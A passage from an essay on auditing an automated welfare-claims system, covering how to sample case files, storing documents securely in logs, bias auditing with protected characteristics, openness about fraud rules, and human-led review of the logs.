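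Some questions need a different sample. Few randomly chosen files will contain an unusual note, so she should draw extra files that do. She can't establish discrimination from a handful of errors, because that requires comparing error rates between groups. She also can't conclude that the system caused a wrong decision, since an unaided caseworker might have made the same mistake. And the pool leaves out people who gave up before submitting a claim, perhaps because a chatbot had told them they didn't qualify.

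### Privacy, security and unread records

Three years of records for 1,000 claims a month come to 36,000 files, many with medical letters and bank statements. If the logs hold copies of everything the system received, the office has created a second archive that could be stolen. It could instead store a pointer to each document and a hash to check whether the document has changed since the decision. This works only as long as the office keeps the original, so it should delete the original and the log record together when the retention period ends.

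Checks for bias need information that the office might otherwise avoid collecting. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes a method that uses applicants' protected characteristics to examine individual hiring decisions. The method keeps these characteristics away from the software that scores applicants, and it sends suspicious cases to a person instead of changing the result automatically. Keeping the data separate from scoring is sensible, but the office would still hold it, and some claimants will refuse to provide it. If many refuse, the audit will have gaps, as the missing entries in New York show.

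Openness can also weaken a system. If the office published the exact rules of its fraud checker, some applicants would learn how to avoid them. That is a poor reason to withhold the rules from a tribunal or auditor, who can read them in confidence. A claimant should still get the facts about her own case, including the March figure that the system used, because she is the most likely to notice an error.

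The most common waste is probably keeping records that nobody reads. Software can sort the logs and pick out odd cases, but Almeida and colleagues argue that people should lead the audits, or machines will end up checking machines with nobody accountable for the result. The benefits office would gain more from giving one auditor a month to read the logs and the authority to reopen cases than from storing another year of logs. Her work would also show the office what to keep, since it has little reason to go on collecting a field that she hasn't used in two years of audits and no tribunal has asked for.
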